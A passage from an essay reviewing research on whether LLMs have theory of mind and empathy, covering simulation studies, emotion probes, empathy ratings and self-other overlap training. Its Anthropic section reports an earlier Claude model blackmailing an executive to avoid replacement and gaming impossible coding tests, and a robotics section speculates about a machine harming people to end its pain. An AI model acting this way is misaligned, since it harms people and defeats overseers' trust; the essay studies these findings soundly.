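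Muchovej and colleagues ran these tests in November 2024 on GPT-4o, which, unlike many newer LLMs, doesn't write out long reasoning before it answers. Reasoning made a large difference to GPT-5 in the letter puzzles and might help here too. Muchovej and colleagues expect other LLMs to fail in the same way, but they tested only GPT-4o. Their method also needs the probabilities that an LLM assigns to possible answers, which some developers don't release. *Let's Put Ourselves in Sally's Shoes* (Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues, 2026) still describes LLMs' theory of mind as below human level.

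### Whether correlations are enough

In *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, Tiehen (2026) gives a reason to expect every standard LLM to fail. He starts from theory theory. If a theory of mind is a theory about causes, which includes claims like "fear causes flight", then having one requires understanding causes. And according to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, no system can learn about causes from correlations alone.

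Tiehen illustrates this with church records from Murcia, in Spain. Between 1600 and 1836, a day was 71% more likely to be rainy if the church there had held prayers for rain within the past month. Someone who knew only this could not tell whether prayer brings rain. The economists who studied the records think that droughts lead people to pray and also tend to end in rain. In Tiehen's view, an LLM learns only which words tend to follow which, so it is always in the position of someone who knows only the correlation.

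This argument is less convincing for LLMs than for a machine that learned only from rainfall tables, because the text LLMs learn from is full of claims about causes, including reports of what happened when somebody intervened. A letter may describe how an apology ended a quarrel, and people learn a good deal about causes from such letters. Tiehen assumes Pearl's view is correct, though he acknowledges that other researchers are more optimistic. He also sets aside simulation theory. If an LLM could understand the widower by thinking as the widower does, it might not need a theory of his mind.

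### Looking for simulation inside LLMs

Some researchers have tried to make LLMs simulate another point of view. In *Think Twice* (2023), Wilf and colleagues turn simulation theory into a two-stage method called SimToM. The LLM first picks out the events in a story that a character knows about, then answers questions using only those events. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) explains that LLMs often get such questions wrong because they reason from everything in the story rather than from what the character knows. Shinoda and colleagues use a simpler method. They write the start of the LLM's answer for it, using words about putting itself in someone else's shoes.

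Both methods improve LLMs' answers, whereas telling people to take someone's perspective made them slightly less accurate in the experiments by Eyal and colleagues. The tasks were different, though, and perspective-taking did help people with the story about Vicki's violin. SimToM's success doesn't show that LLMs simulate anyone. If one clerk crossed out the sentences about Anne moving the sandwich, a second clerk who read only the rest would know where Sally would look, and neither would need to imagine being Sally.

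To find out what LLMs do without such help, researchers have to examine their internal activity. Several groups have found that this activity carries information about characters' beliefs, and that it distinguishes a character's false belief from what is true in the story. We would expect this if the LLM keeps Sally's belief separate from the facts. But the activity can contain information that the LLM doesn't use to produce its answer, which is why the Othello researchers edited their model's activity as well as reading it.

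In *Testing Simulation Theory in LLMs' Theory of Mind*, Aoki and Kawahara (2025) did something similar with two LLMs, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. In one story, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker replaces the oat milk with almond milk while she isn't looking. The LLMs had to say which milk Noor believes is in the pitcher. They answered 198 and 196 of 200 such questions correctly.

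The researchers then rewrote each story to put the LLM in Noor's position. The new version began "You are working as a barista" and left out the swap, since Noor didn't know about it. They reasoned that if an LLM simulates Noor while reading the original story, its internal activity should be related to the activity it has when it is the barista. They used most of the stories to find a mathematical rule for converting one kind of activity into the other.

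Aoki and Kawahara tested the rule on the remaining stories, about 40 for each LLM. In another version, "you" see the coworker swap the milk. While the LLM was answering the question about Noor, they changed its activity so that the rule would convert it into something closer to the activity for this version. If the LLM worked out Noor's belief by simulating her, it should now say she believes the pitcher contains almond milk. As a control, they also changed the activity towards the version without the swap, which should not have changed the answer.

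The researchers subtracted the proportion of answers that changed in the control from the proportion that changed in the main test. If simulation explained everything, the result would be 1. The largest difference was about 0.23 for Llama and 0.20 for Qwen, or eight or nine stories out of 40. These were the best results from 176 combinations of settings for each LLM, most of which had little or no effect, so they may be partly due to luck.

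Aoki and Kawahara conclude that simulation may partly explain how these LLMs reason about beliefs. But the LLMs could be using a theory of minds instead. The activity the researchers added probably contained the information that someone believes the milk is almond milk, and an LLM that used a theory of minds would also change its answer if it received that information. To tell these explanations apart, researchers could change something that affects how the LLM reaches its own conclusions about milk, and see whether its judgements about Noor change in the same way. If the LLM is simulating Noor, they should, because it would be using the same process for both.

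### Writing in the widower's voice

Suppose someone tells an LLM about the piano and asks it to write the widower's diary for the evening after the dealer's visit. It writes, "He looked at the lid, then the legs, and never asked who played." The LLM may be describing the widower, by representing what he is like and writing what such a man would write. It may be imagining his position and writing from there. Or it may only be continuing a familiar kind of text about old men and pianos. The word "I" elsewhere in the diary isn't evidence of imagining, because an LLM can write in the first person as easily as in the third.

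We can test the last possibility by giving the LLM a fact that the widower doesn't know, for example that his wife had promised the piano to the girl next door. The diary shouldn't mention the promise, but if someone asks the LLM outside the diary who was meant to have the piano, it should name the girl. We then tell the LLM that the widower has found a letter about the promise. The next entry should change in ways that nobody spelled out, perhaps with relief that he didn't sell the piano, or hurt that his wife never told him. An LLM that did this reliably with many invented people would be representing each person individually and keeping that person's beliefs apart from the facts.

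It is harder to tell whether an LLM writing the widower's diary would be describing him or imagining his position. It is re-enacting his thinking, in Heal's sense, if it reasons from his beliefs the way it normally reasons about pianos and promises, and describing him if it relies on separate information about how widowers behave. Aoki and Kawahara's experiment is a first attempt to detect this kind of difference, but its results are too weak to settle the question. Re-enactment seems more likely where the diary contains correct conclusions that no story about widowers would include, since an LLM has no obvious need for a second way of working out what follows from a promise.

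Even then, re-enactment in this sense is closer to supposing than to experiential imagination. The LLM could work out that the widower would be hurt without imagining the hurt. It is also unclear whether the LLM has a point of view of its own. The neighbour imagines the widower's evening and then goes back to her own opinions about the piano. An LLM usually goes back to being a helpful assistant, but its developers trained it to write in that voice too. If it has no beliefs beyond those of whichever character it is writing as, it can produce the widower's point of view but has none of its own to set aside.

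## Whether machines can empathise

An LLM might correctly work out that the widower would be hurt to learn of his wife's promise, and feel nothing about it. Many people think this is why machines can't empathise. Their argument is short:

1. To empathise with someone, one must have a feeling that matches or suits theirs.
2. Machines do not have feelings.
3. So machines cannot empathise.

*Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* makes a typical argument against machine empathy. It accepts that AI will probably recognise emotions well, but argues that AI does not share a patient's joy or sorrow, so any reply that claims to is untruthful, however eloquent.

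Premise 1 is true of affective empathy by definition, but false of cognitive empathy, which only requires identifying what someone feels. The argument therefore can't show that machines lack cognitive empathy. Premise 2 is hard to check and too weak for the conclusion. If no machine has feelings now, it follows only that no machine empathises now. Anyone who says that machines *cannot* empathise needs a reason to think that no machine will ever feel.

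### Obstacles in principle

*In principle obstacles for empathic AI* (Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather, 2021) argues that AI can't replace human empathy in health care, and that the obstacles are not only technical. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (Schaich Borg and Read, 2024) explains that Montemayor and his co-authors accept that some parts of empathy are unconscious, but think that conveying genuine care requires consciously practising empathic attention. Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?* quotes a recap of the argument, according to which nobody can mechanise emotional intelligence because emotions have biological roots and simulating them is "strategic and unreasonable".

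Human emotions have biological roots. Fear, for example, prepares an animal's body to run. But this doesn't show that machines can't feel, because the human ability to do arithmetic has biological roots too, and calculators can do arithmetic. To permanently rule out machines that feel, someone would have to show that feeling depends on something only living things have. Nobody has shown whether it does.

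The complaint about strategy is easier to assess. A dealer who looks sorrowful because it helps him buy pianos cheaply is not empathising, even if he is capable of sorrow. An LLM may produce sympathetic words because people rated such replies highly during its training. This is a good reason not to treat the words as evidence of feeling, but it doesn't show that there is none, because a nurse may also have learned in training which words comfort people and still mean them.

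### Anger without feeling angry

Perhaps a machine could share someone's emotion without feeling anything. Vaidya (2024) argues in *Can machines have emotions?* that some emotions don't require feelings. Suppose someone has seriously harmed you, but after years of meditation you can calm yourself until your body is relaxed and you feel nothing. You still judge that this person wronged you, and you may act on that judgement later. Vaidya thinks you are still angry. If so, anger requires the judgement but not the feeling or the racing pulse.

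Vaidya draws on the philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who holds that anger involves a set of beliefs. An angry person believes that someone willingly did significant damage to them, or to someone or something close to them, and that it would be right to punish the culprit. Vaidya expects machines to achieve general intelligence eventually, and thinks they could then make such judgements, reason from them and act on them, and so be angry. He doesn't think they could be in a rage, because rage has to be felt.

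One objection is that calming yourself changes the emotion as well as the feeling. Vaidya replies that this would create a new kind of anger every time someone's heart rate fell slightly. But an opponent can avoid this by saying that anger fades as the feeling does, until only the judgement remains. A man who quarrelled with his business partner ten years ago may still judge that his partner treated him badly. Vaidya seems committed to saying that he is still angry, though most of us would say he isn't.

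Vaidya's argument doesn't show that machines can empathise, because he lists empathy, sympathy and compassion among the states that are essentially feelings. He doesn't claim that a machine shares the widower's anger if it makes the same judgement about the dealer. If it did, sharing an emotion would be no different from agreeing with someone, but a solicitor could agree with every word of the widower's complaint while being bored by it.

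### Defining empathy by what it does

Another response is to reject premise 1 by redefining empathy. *Rethinking empathy in the age of AI*, a 2026 paper, starts from the fact that people who turn to AI for support often report feeling cared for. It accepts that AI lacks the embodied emotional experience at the centre of older definitions, but proposes defining empathy by the functions it serves in different relationships. On this definition, the functions need not all occur together.

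*Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* points out that health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. A nurse at the end of a long shift can do both while feeling very little. By this definition AI can plausibly be empathic, and anyone who objects that it doesn't feel is holding it to a stricter standard than medicine usually applies to its staff.

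That is a fair reply to someone who uses the medical definition for nurses and a different one for machines, but it leaves open whether anything in the machine responds to the widower's grief with feeling. Suppose a company director's secretary writes the widower a letter of condolence and signs it with the director's name. If we define condolence by its effect on the recipient, the director has condoled with him. The widower might still want to know whether the director had given him a thought, and he couldn't learn that from the definition. Redefining empathy in this way raises a different question, which is worth asking, but doesn't answer the original one.

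Schaich Borg and Read avoid choosing one definition. The word has become very loose, and Audi even markets a self-driving car as an "empathic mobility partner". They list 17 distinctions that different accounts of empathy make, such as whether the empathiser must be accurate, must be conscious, or must act on what they learn. They then ask which of these abilities three medical uses of AI would need:

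- A program that answers medical questions needs to encourage patients to listen and to ask again. It could do this with a rough idea of how they feel.
- An assistant for a confused or disabled person needs more detailed and accurate knowledge of what that person believes, feels and notices, for example whether they have seen the traffic. It may help if the assistant imitates concern, but it doesn't need to have any.
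- A care provider, such as a therapist, has to care about the patient. Schaich Borg and Read define this use so that it requires real feelings about the patient's welfare, which lead reliably to action. They think patients would plausibly want those feelings to be conscious.

They say that nobody knows how to build an AI care provider of this sort, or whether it will ever be possible. They suggest that developers publish something like a nutrition label to tell users which of the 17 abilities a system has. This is more useful than a single new definition, because it would stop a company from truthfully advertising that its product identifies sadness while letting customers infer that it feels sad for them. But the line about feelings would still be difficult to fill in without knowing what happens inside the system.

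### Reading emotions inside an LLM

Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026), in *From Encoding to Generation*, examined the internal activity of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small LLM from Meta. They used short descriptions of situations that people had labelled with an emotion. For example, "Someone broke my window with a soccer ball" was labelled "angry". They chose ten emotions, with 400 descriptions of each.

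An LLM processes text in a series of layers. For each layer, the researchers trained a probe to identify the emotion in a description from the LLM's internal activity. The best probe, at layer 11, correctly identified the emotion in 63.6% of new descriptions. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, and a simple program that only looked at which words occurred was right 54.6% of the time. So the LLM's activity contains information about emotions beyond the choice of words, but most of the probe's success could have come from words such as "scared". The probe had particular trouble with similar emotions. Probes trained to separate just two emotions could tell "lonely" from "furious" 98.8% of the time, but "afraid" from "terrified" only 60.3% of the time, slightly worse than the word-based program.

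The researchers then asked what happens to this information when the LLM replies. For each emotion, they averaged the layer-11 activity for its 400 descriptions and subtracted the average for all 4,000. This gave a direction representing what is distinctive about that emotion, such as fury. They used cosine similarity to measure how closely other activity lined up with this direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

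They told the LLM that it was a medical assistant and had it write one- or two-sentence replies to 200 messages. The similarity between the LLM's activity and the direction for the user's emotion averaged 0.239 for the users' messages and 0.125 for the replies. The similarity fell in 77% of cases. It fell most for "furious" and "angry", hardly changed for "hopeful", and rose slightly for "grateful".

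Bollepally and colleagues define affective empathy as generating an appropriate response to another person's emotion. This definition doesn't mention feeling, so even a perfect result wouldn't affect premise 2. The fall in similarity isn't necessarily a failure by their definition, because an appropriate reply to fury need not resemble fury. If the widower rang a friend and shouted about the dealer, the friend might do best to speak slowly and ask what happened. The researchers recognise this, but they also consider a less flattering explanation, that training has given the LLM a preference for positive or neutral language.

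Some details make me suspect the second explanation. The direction for "grateful" was the closest match for 85% of the replies to grateful people, while the direction for "devastated" was the closest match for none of those to devastated people. Some messages also gave little sign of the emotion in their label. One "grateful" message read, "My car broke down on my way to work yesterday." If a reply to that message matched "grateful", the match is more likely to reflect the LLM's usual cheerfulness than insight into the driver. But each emotion had only 20 replies, and the study included no replies from good human listeners for comparison and no ratings of empathy.

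Like other probe studies, this one doesn't show whether the LLM uses the information that the probe found. Even if it does, a state can represent fury without being fury, as a detailed description in a psychology textbook does.

### Changing emotion patterns in Claude

On the role view, emotions are states defined by what they do, so an angry machine must not only represent anger but also have a state that affects its choices as anger does. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) describes a search for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the LLM write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then fed the stories back in and recorded the pattern of internal activity typical of each emotion.

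The researchers checked that the patterns responded to more than emotional words. In one test, a user said they had taken a dose of Tylenol, a painkiller, and asked for advice. As the researchers raised the dose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern weaker, though only the number in the message had changed.

They then tested what the patterns do by steering the LLM, which means strengthening or weakening a pattern while it works. Steering had effects in three sets of experiments:

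- **Preferences.** The researchers offered Claude pairs of activities from a list of 64. If they strengthened a pleasant emotion while it read about an activity, it became more likely to choose that activity.
- **Blackmail.** An earlier, unreleased version of the LLM played an email assistant at a fictional company. It learned that it was about to be replaced, and that the executive responsible was having an affair. Across scenarios like this, it resorted to blackmail 22% of the time. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate and strengthening "calm" lowered it. With strong "anger", the LLM revealed the affair to the whole company, which threw away its chance to blackmail anyone.
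- **Cheating.** The researchers gave Claude programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. "Desperate" made it more likely to find a trick that satisfied the tests without solving the problem, and "calm" made it less likely.

These results go further than the Llama study, because the researchers changed the patterns and the behaviour changed too. Desperate people also take risks and cut corners, and furious people sometimes wreck their own plans. Anthropic calls the patterns part of "functional emotions" and says the results don't show whether the LLM feels anything. The company was studying its own product, so it would help if outsiders repeated the work. Stanford University's Luo Lab considers it debatable whether we can learn about emotion in biological brains from such findings.

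On the role view, the patterns play part of an emotion's role, since they respond to situations, affect preferences and influence decisions. But they mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text the LLM is reading or about to write. When Claude writes a story, the patterns follow the character's emotions, and may return to Claude's own when the story ends. The widower's grief, by contrast, lasts for months, comes back when he doesn't want it, and changes what he notices about a room.

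There is less evidence about empathy in particular. When a user wrote, "Everything is just terrible right now", the "loving" pattern became active before and during Claude's sympathetic reply. The pattern may contribute to the sympathy, but Anthropic doesn't report a steering experiment on replies to unhappy people. Researchers could test this by weakening the pattern and checking whether the replies only become colder or also miss what is troubling the user.

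The blackmail scenario offers a better clue. The "desperate" pattern became active when the LLM read emails in which the executive begged a colleague to keep quiet, and again when it considered its own position. So it used the same pattern for another person's desperation and for its own desperate behaviour. This resembles the overlap that neuroscientists find between feeling an emotion and recognising it in someone else, and a simulation theorist might welcome it. But the LLM did not treat the executive more kindly for having registered his desperation, and quite often blackmailed him.

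### Asking a machine how it feels

Williams and Rosman (2025), in *Heartificial Intelligence*, gave 11 language models the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire, on which people report how often they respond to others with feeling. GPT-4o scored highest of the models, with 14 on a scale from 0 to 64, while psychology students in an earlier study averaged about 44.6. But GPT-4o got 80% on a test of working out people's emotions from their situations, compared with 71% for a group of psychology students. Williams and Rosman conclude that language models are strong in cognitive empathy and weak in affective empathy.

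Oddly, five of the 11 models scored exactly 0 on the questionnaire. Half of its 16 statements describe a *lack* of empathy, such as being undisturbed by other people's misfortunes, and the standard scoring reverses them. A model that answered "never" to everything should therefore get 32. To get 0, it would have to give the least empathetic answer to every statement. The paper doesn't explain the zeros, but it seems more likely that some models refused to answer, or that the researchers added up the answers without reversing any.

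The main problem, which correct scoring would not solve, is that an LLM's score is not good evidence for or against premise 2. People's reports about their feelings are unreliable, as Williams and Rosman acknowledge, but we have independent reasons to think that people have feelings. An LLM learned to talk about feelings from people who had them, and its developers then trained how it talks about itself. They could train an LLM without feelings to describe them movingly, or an LLM with feelings, if there were one, to deny having any.

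An LLM's report of its own state would be better evidence if it depended on that state. Researchers could steer an LLM towards desperation without telling it, ask how it was, and see whether its answer changed. Any change would have to come from the LLM's internal activity, since nothing in the conversation would reveal the steering. But the answer might not change. In Anthropic's cheating experiments, when researchers strengthened the "desperate" pattern, Claude sometimes cheated more while its written reasoning remained calm and methodical. Even if an LLM did report its patterns accurately, this would show that it could detect them, but not that they felt like anything.

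### Machines with something to regulate

The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio thinks that feelings depend on having a body to keep alive. A baby cries when it is hungry or cold because its body is moving away from the conditions it needs. If he is right, an LLM doesn't feel because engineers have built it without such a body. In 2019, Kingson Man and Damasio proposed building robots from soft, easily damaged materials, with sensors to monitor their condition. Such a robot would have to look after itself to keep working, and they suggested that it might develop something like feelings.

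Some machines already look after themselves in a small way. *Your Robot Will Feel You Now* (Lim and Yalçin, 2026) compares a robot's low battery to hunger and its overheated motors to being too hot. A robot vacuum cleaner returns to its charger when its battery is low, but nobody thinks it feels bad about this. Lim and Yalçin therefore describe an artificial version of the insula, the brain area that Damasio thinks turns signals from the body into conscious feelings. The robot would send signals about all its problems through one hub, rather than having a separate rule for each. The hub would classify the robot's condition as good or bad and adjust its behaviour. A robot that was stuck or low on power might slow down, as a tired dog lies down.

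Lim and Yalçin doubt that a programmed list of bad states would be enough for empathy. They compare it to a theme-park castle, which has the right towers but wasn't built the way real castles were. They think a robot's empathy would be more authentic if it developed as a child's does. Lim and Hiroshi Okuno built a basic robot of this sort in 2015. It had physical states and an artificial insula, and it learned from caregivers who praised, scolded and comforted it.

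This history may make the robot more convincing, but it is unclear why it should affect whether the robot feels. If engineers copied the trained robot's memory into a new robot, the two would behave identically, and it would be strange if only the first could feel. Lim and Yalçin themselves note that robots could build on one another's learning.

Having needs is also a long way from empathising. In 2023, Leonardo Christov-Moore and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argued that a machine that reads people's feelings without sharing them could behave like a person with psychopathy. They proposed giving machines a vulnerable body, then having them draw on their own vulnerability to respond to people's. The second step is essential because a robot that cares only about its battery has a reason to compete with others for the socket. As with Haugeland's stories, it might also have no idea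 why anyone minds being embarrassed.

The second step could also go wrong if another person's distress became the robot's own, because the robot could then relieve it by looking away, like the man at the back of the funeral who wants to leave. Lim and Yalçin raise the more worrying possibility that a machine driven to end its own pain might try to eliminate whatever causes it, including the people who came to it for empathy. They also point out that building a machine that can suffer would be morally fraught, and ask whether the benefits could justify it. This objection applies only if the project succeeds, and nobody has yet shown that any robot with an artificial insula feels anything.

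### Making an LLM represent itself and others alike

Other researchers have borrowed a feature of human empathy without trying to create feelings. In *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (2024), Marc Carauleanu and colleagues described a method called self-other overlap, based on the overlap that neuroscientists find in people's brains. The method uses pairs of prompts that differ only in whether they are about the LLM or someone else. Further training then reduces the difference between the LLM's internal activity for the two. The researchers hoped this would make the LLM less deceptive, since deceiving someone involves treating their beliefs differently from one's own.

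In the researchers' main test, a burglar called Bob asks which of two rooms he should rob. The prompt gives the LLM the location of an expensive object and the goal of keeping it. Before the extra training, a model with 7 billion adjustable numbers sent Bob to the wrong room 73.6% of the time, compared with 17.2% afterwards. For two larger models, the rate fell from 100% to 9.3% and 2.7%. The researchers found little or no loss of performance on general tasks.

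These effects are large, but they probably have little to do with empathy. If the training makes the LLM treat "Where should Bob go?" more like "Where would I go?", it will name the room with the expensive object. It would then be honest with Bob because it had partly stopped distinguishing his position from its own, which doesn't require caring about him. Honesty is also an awkward goal for this test, because many kind and honest people would lie to a burglar, particularly if he were planning to rob someone else.

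The method would also work against empathy if pushed far enough. Schaich Borg and Read note that many definitions require the empathiser to distinguish their own experiences from the other person's. An LLM that represented Sally's beliefs exactly as it represented its own would expect her to look for her sandwich under the couch. But the training only reduces the difference between the two representations, so an LLM may keep enough of it to avoid this mistake. Even so, the widower's brother illustrates too much overlap. He assumes that the widower feels about the piano as he would, and honestly advises him to take the money.

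## Feeling understood and being understood

The widower won't feel that his brother understands him, and he will be right, but the feeling is less reliable with other people. Suppose he posts a few lines about the dealer on a bereavement forum, and a stranger replies that a piano can hold a whole marriage and nobody should have to put a price on it. The widower may feel understood, and other members may find the reply understanding. But if he was really upset because he was ashamed of having mocked his wife's playing, the stranger has not understood him. The autistic pupil who wrote down that Thursdays are bad understands him better, although nobody would call her notes empathetic.

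Research on empathy from AI has mostly measured how replies read and how they make people feel. Anyone can judge whether a reply reads as understanding, but only the person receiving it can report whether they feel understood. Feeling understood is different from being understood, which depends on whether the other party's view of the person is accurate.

### Ava and Mia

In *Being Understood*, Dishaw (2024) asks what people want when they want to be understood. In his example, Ava has decided to leave her job of twenty years. She tells her spouse, Mia, that the work has become dull and that she fears it makes no difference in the world. Mia says "Noted" and believes every word, but doesn't try to see the decision from Ava's side. Ava may feel as lonely as she did before she spoke, even though they now agree about everything. Dishaw thinks this is because Mia has only copied Ava's beliefs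 and contributed nothing of her own.

In another version, Mia says that Ava is having a mid-life crisis, as people her age often do. Mia may be right, and she may even know whether Ava would have resigned if she had been single or had worked there for only ten years. Dishaw accepts that Mia then understands why Ava is leaving. But Ava still won't feel understood, because her reasons were dullness and futility, and Mia's explanation doesn't mention them. Likewise, if the improved dealer explained the widower's refusal entirely by statistics about bereaved households, he would understand the refusal, but the widower wouldn't feel understood.

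Dishaw also thinks Grimm asks too much when he requires us to see the other person's aim as good. Someone may be torn between spending a month with their family and spending it working, while believing the work is no reason to hesitate. A mentor who used to be obsessed with success can remember how compelling such reasons looked, and so understand the hesitation without approving of it. On Dishaw's account, understanding someone's decision means seeing their reasons *as* justifying it, whether or not we believe they do. He compares this to seeing a stick in water as bent while knowing it is straight.

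This resembles Bailey's humane understanding, but it may be easier to achieve, because Dishaw doesn't say that seeing a reason in this way requires an emotion. He also uses it to explain why people want to be understood. If Mia understood Ava, Mia's thoughts about Ava would be accurate and her own. Ava would then be present in Mia's mind as she really is, which Dishaw regards as a way of being with another person.

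An LLM's reply might only restate the widower's message in better prose, or it might offer an original interpretation that is wrong. A rating of how empathetic the reply seems would not reveal either failure.

### The same machine under two labels

People generally rate LLMs' replies highly. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025), 556 people compared replies to descriptions of personal experiences. They rated the AI's replies as more compassionate than those of trained crisis responders, and they still rated the AI's replies above human writers' when they knew who had written each one. However, the participants were judging replies to other people, so their ratings show only how the replies read.

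*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), by Rubin and colleagues, reports nine studies in which 6,282 participants described their own emotional situations and received replies written by an LLM. The researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. Participants who believed a person had replied rated the replies as more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Of these participants, those who suspected that the person had used AI gave lower ratings.

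An LLM wrote the replies under both labels, so the difference can't be due to how well the replies fitted people's situations. According to Harvard D3, a Harvard University institute, the label mattered when replies expressed shared feeling or concern, but made almost no difference when they focused on understanding the person's situation.

*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* compares ChatGPT's replies on an online forum with those of physicians. ChatGPT's replies averaged 3.25 for empathy, and the physicians' averaged 2.60. People also gave higher ratings to any reply they thought a physician had written, so the highest ratings went to ChatGPT's replies labeled as a physician's.

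The label's effect may be a reasonable response rather than prejudice against machines. "I felt sick when I read what he said to you" is a claim about the writer, and it is good evidence that someone felt sick only if a person wrote it. Participants who saw the human label drew a sensible conclusion from false information. They felt that a person had shared their feelings when no person had written to them, which shows how mistaken the feeling of being understood can be.

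### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

In the first three studies of *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants imagined themselves in a series of situations. In one, they arrive at their parents' house to tell their father how much they care about him, and find that he has died in his sleep. Each time, participants chose between two decks of cards, accurately labelled "HUMAN" and "AI", and read a reply from the source they had chosen. They then rated the reply on seven-point scales.

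| Study | Participants | Writers of the human replies | How often people chose a human | AI's lead in ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 152 | Undergraduate research assistants | 57.1% | 0.89 |
| 2 | 196 | The same assistants | 57.8% | 0.83 for empathy, 0.84 for feeling heard |
| 3 | 195 | Crisis responders and highly rated amateurs | 62.1% | 0.18 for empathy, 0.21 for feeling heard |

Wenger and colleagues call this the "AI empathy choice paradox". The preference for humans was modest, and in the first study a quarter of the participants chose the AI more often than not. The AI's lead was much smaller in the third study, where the researchers used carefully selected human replies. Much of its advantage in the first two studies may therefore have come from comparing it with students who were not especially good at writing to people in distress.

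In the fourth study, researchers asked 148 people to describe six events from their own lives and choose who should reply to each. Paid strangers or ChatGPT then replied to up to two of the events. *Do people want empathy from AI?*, the team's account of the research, reports the same overall pattern, in which people choose humans but rate the AI's replies higher. *The AI empathy paradox* puts the rate of choosing humans at 57% to 62% across all four studies.

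People can do this without being inconsistent, because choosing a source and rating a text are different decisions. Many people would rather have a clumsy letter from a friend than an elegant one from a company. But friendship can't explain these results, since the human writers were strangers.

The first three studies also cannot show whether anyone understood the participants, because the participants were imagining their troubles and the writers had composed their replies in advance for whoever might read them. In the fourth study, participants wrote about real troubles, so there was something for the writer to understand. A woman who wrote about a quarrel with her sister could say whether the reply made her feel heard. But the researchers did not test whether the writer, human or machine, could tell what had hurt her most or what she was likely to do next.

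### Experts, lay people and LLMs as judges

If LLMs could judge empathy reliably, developers could check far more conversations than people have time to read. Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues tested this in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), using 200 text conversations in which one person shared a problem and another tried to help. Three experts, online workers and three LLMs answered the same questions about the helpers, 21 in all, from four rating schemes.

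The researchers measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and which counts small disagreements less than large ones. The median kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and an LLM, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and the online workers.

Experts agreed most about things they could point to in the text and least about some of the questions closest to understanding. The median kappa was 0.69 for whether the helper encouraged the other person to say more, 0.43 for whether the helper used paraphrase to demonstrate understanding, and 0.29 for a similar question in another scheme.

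In one of the four sets of conversations, the people who had sought support also rated the replies. On six questions about how a reply would make them feel, the experts' median agreement with them was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the online workers. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the workers and the support-seekers may both have tended to give high marks, which would make them look more alike than they were. Even so, an LLM that judges replies as experts do may be a poor guide to whether people feel understood. In another of the four sets, the one sharing the trouble wasn't human, so there was no person to understand.

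*HEART* (2026) compares how well people and LLMs give emotional support and how they judge it. Twelve people and 16 LLMs continued 300 emotional-support conversations, and judges compared pairs of replies without knowing who wrote them. When one reply came from a person and the other from an LLM, human judges preferred the LLM's in 46.8% of cases and the person's in 35.8%, and the rest were ties. LLM judges agreed with human judges 78.7% of the time, almost as often as human judges agreed with one another (79.5%).

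This agreement fell to 61.3% in ambiguous cases, where the human judges had no clear consensus. In these cases, the LLM judges tended to favour warm replies that would have suited almost any conversation. That is a serious weakness, because such replies provide little evidence that the writer has understood the particular person. The company Hippocratic AI helped to produce the benchmark and its model came second in the rankings, so an independent comparison would be useful.

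*HEART* explicitly measures how empathetic replies sound to judges, not how supported the recipients feel. The judges were reading other people's conversations. They could tell that a reply referred to a detail someone had given about his mother, but not whether he had mentioned her because he missed her or was still angry with her.

### A template for sympathy

Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, looked at what the replies contain. They defined ten tactics, such as paraphrasing what the person said, validating a feeling, giving advice, asking a question and sharing a similar experience. They labelled the tactics in 303 replies from three LLMs and 290 from people with a background in psychology, all responding to Reddit posts. Readers again rated the LLMs' replies as more empathetic.

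Most of the LLMs' replies followed one template. After an optional expression of sorrow, they paraphrased the problem and told the writer that the feeling was understandable. They then alternated between further reassurance and advice or information, which was often linked to the person's situation. The template matched 83% to 90% of each LLM's replies but only 40% of the human ones. In a later test, it matched 60% to 83% of replies from three newer LLMs and 6% of popular comments by Reddit users.

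Replies that follow a template can still differ. An LLM that paraphrases the widower's message will mention the piano and the dealer, and Gueorguieva and colleagues distinguish such a reply from an automated voicemail message. But Mia could also have paraphrased Ava. To show it had understood the widower, an LLM would have to add something he hadn't said but would recognise as true.

The LLMs in the first comparison also rarely asked questions. Between 1% and 11% of replies contained one, depending on the LLM. In experiments by Eyal and colleagues, asking was by far the best way to find out what a partner thought, so the most popular replies often left out the step most likely to lead to understanding. The design partly explains this, since each LLM wrote a single reply and would never have seen an answer. LLMs might ask more in a longer conversation.

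Researchers could test how much people's ratings depend on the template by swapping replies. Half of the participants would receive the reply an LLM wrote to them, and the other half would receive a reply it wrote to someone with a similar problem, with any details that would reveal the swap removed. If both groups felt equally understood, the feeling would depend little on whether the LLM had grasped their particular situation.

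In the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton offers the wisdom of crowds as an explanation for why LLMs do so well. In 1906 the statistician Francis Galton collected guesses about the weight of an animal at a livestock fair, and their average was very close to the truth because individual errors cancelled out. Thornton thinks LLMs similarly combine the ways in which countless people have comforted one another, without any one person's clumsiness, to produce what he calls "a synthesis of human empathy".

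This fits the evidence about templates and explains why a reply can read well without any feeling behind it, but it explains less about understanding. Galton's crowd had all seen the same animal, while the people whose letters and posts trained an LLM were consoling different people about different losses. Averaging their words would remove the awkward phrases but also whatever applied to only one person, so the result should suit a typical widower better than one who is secretly ashamed.

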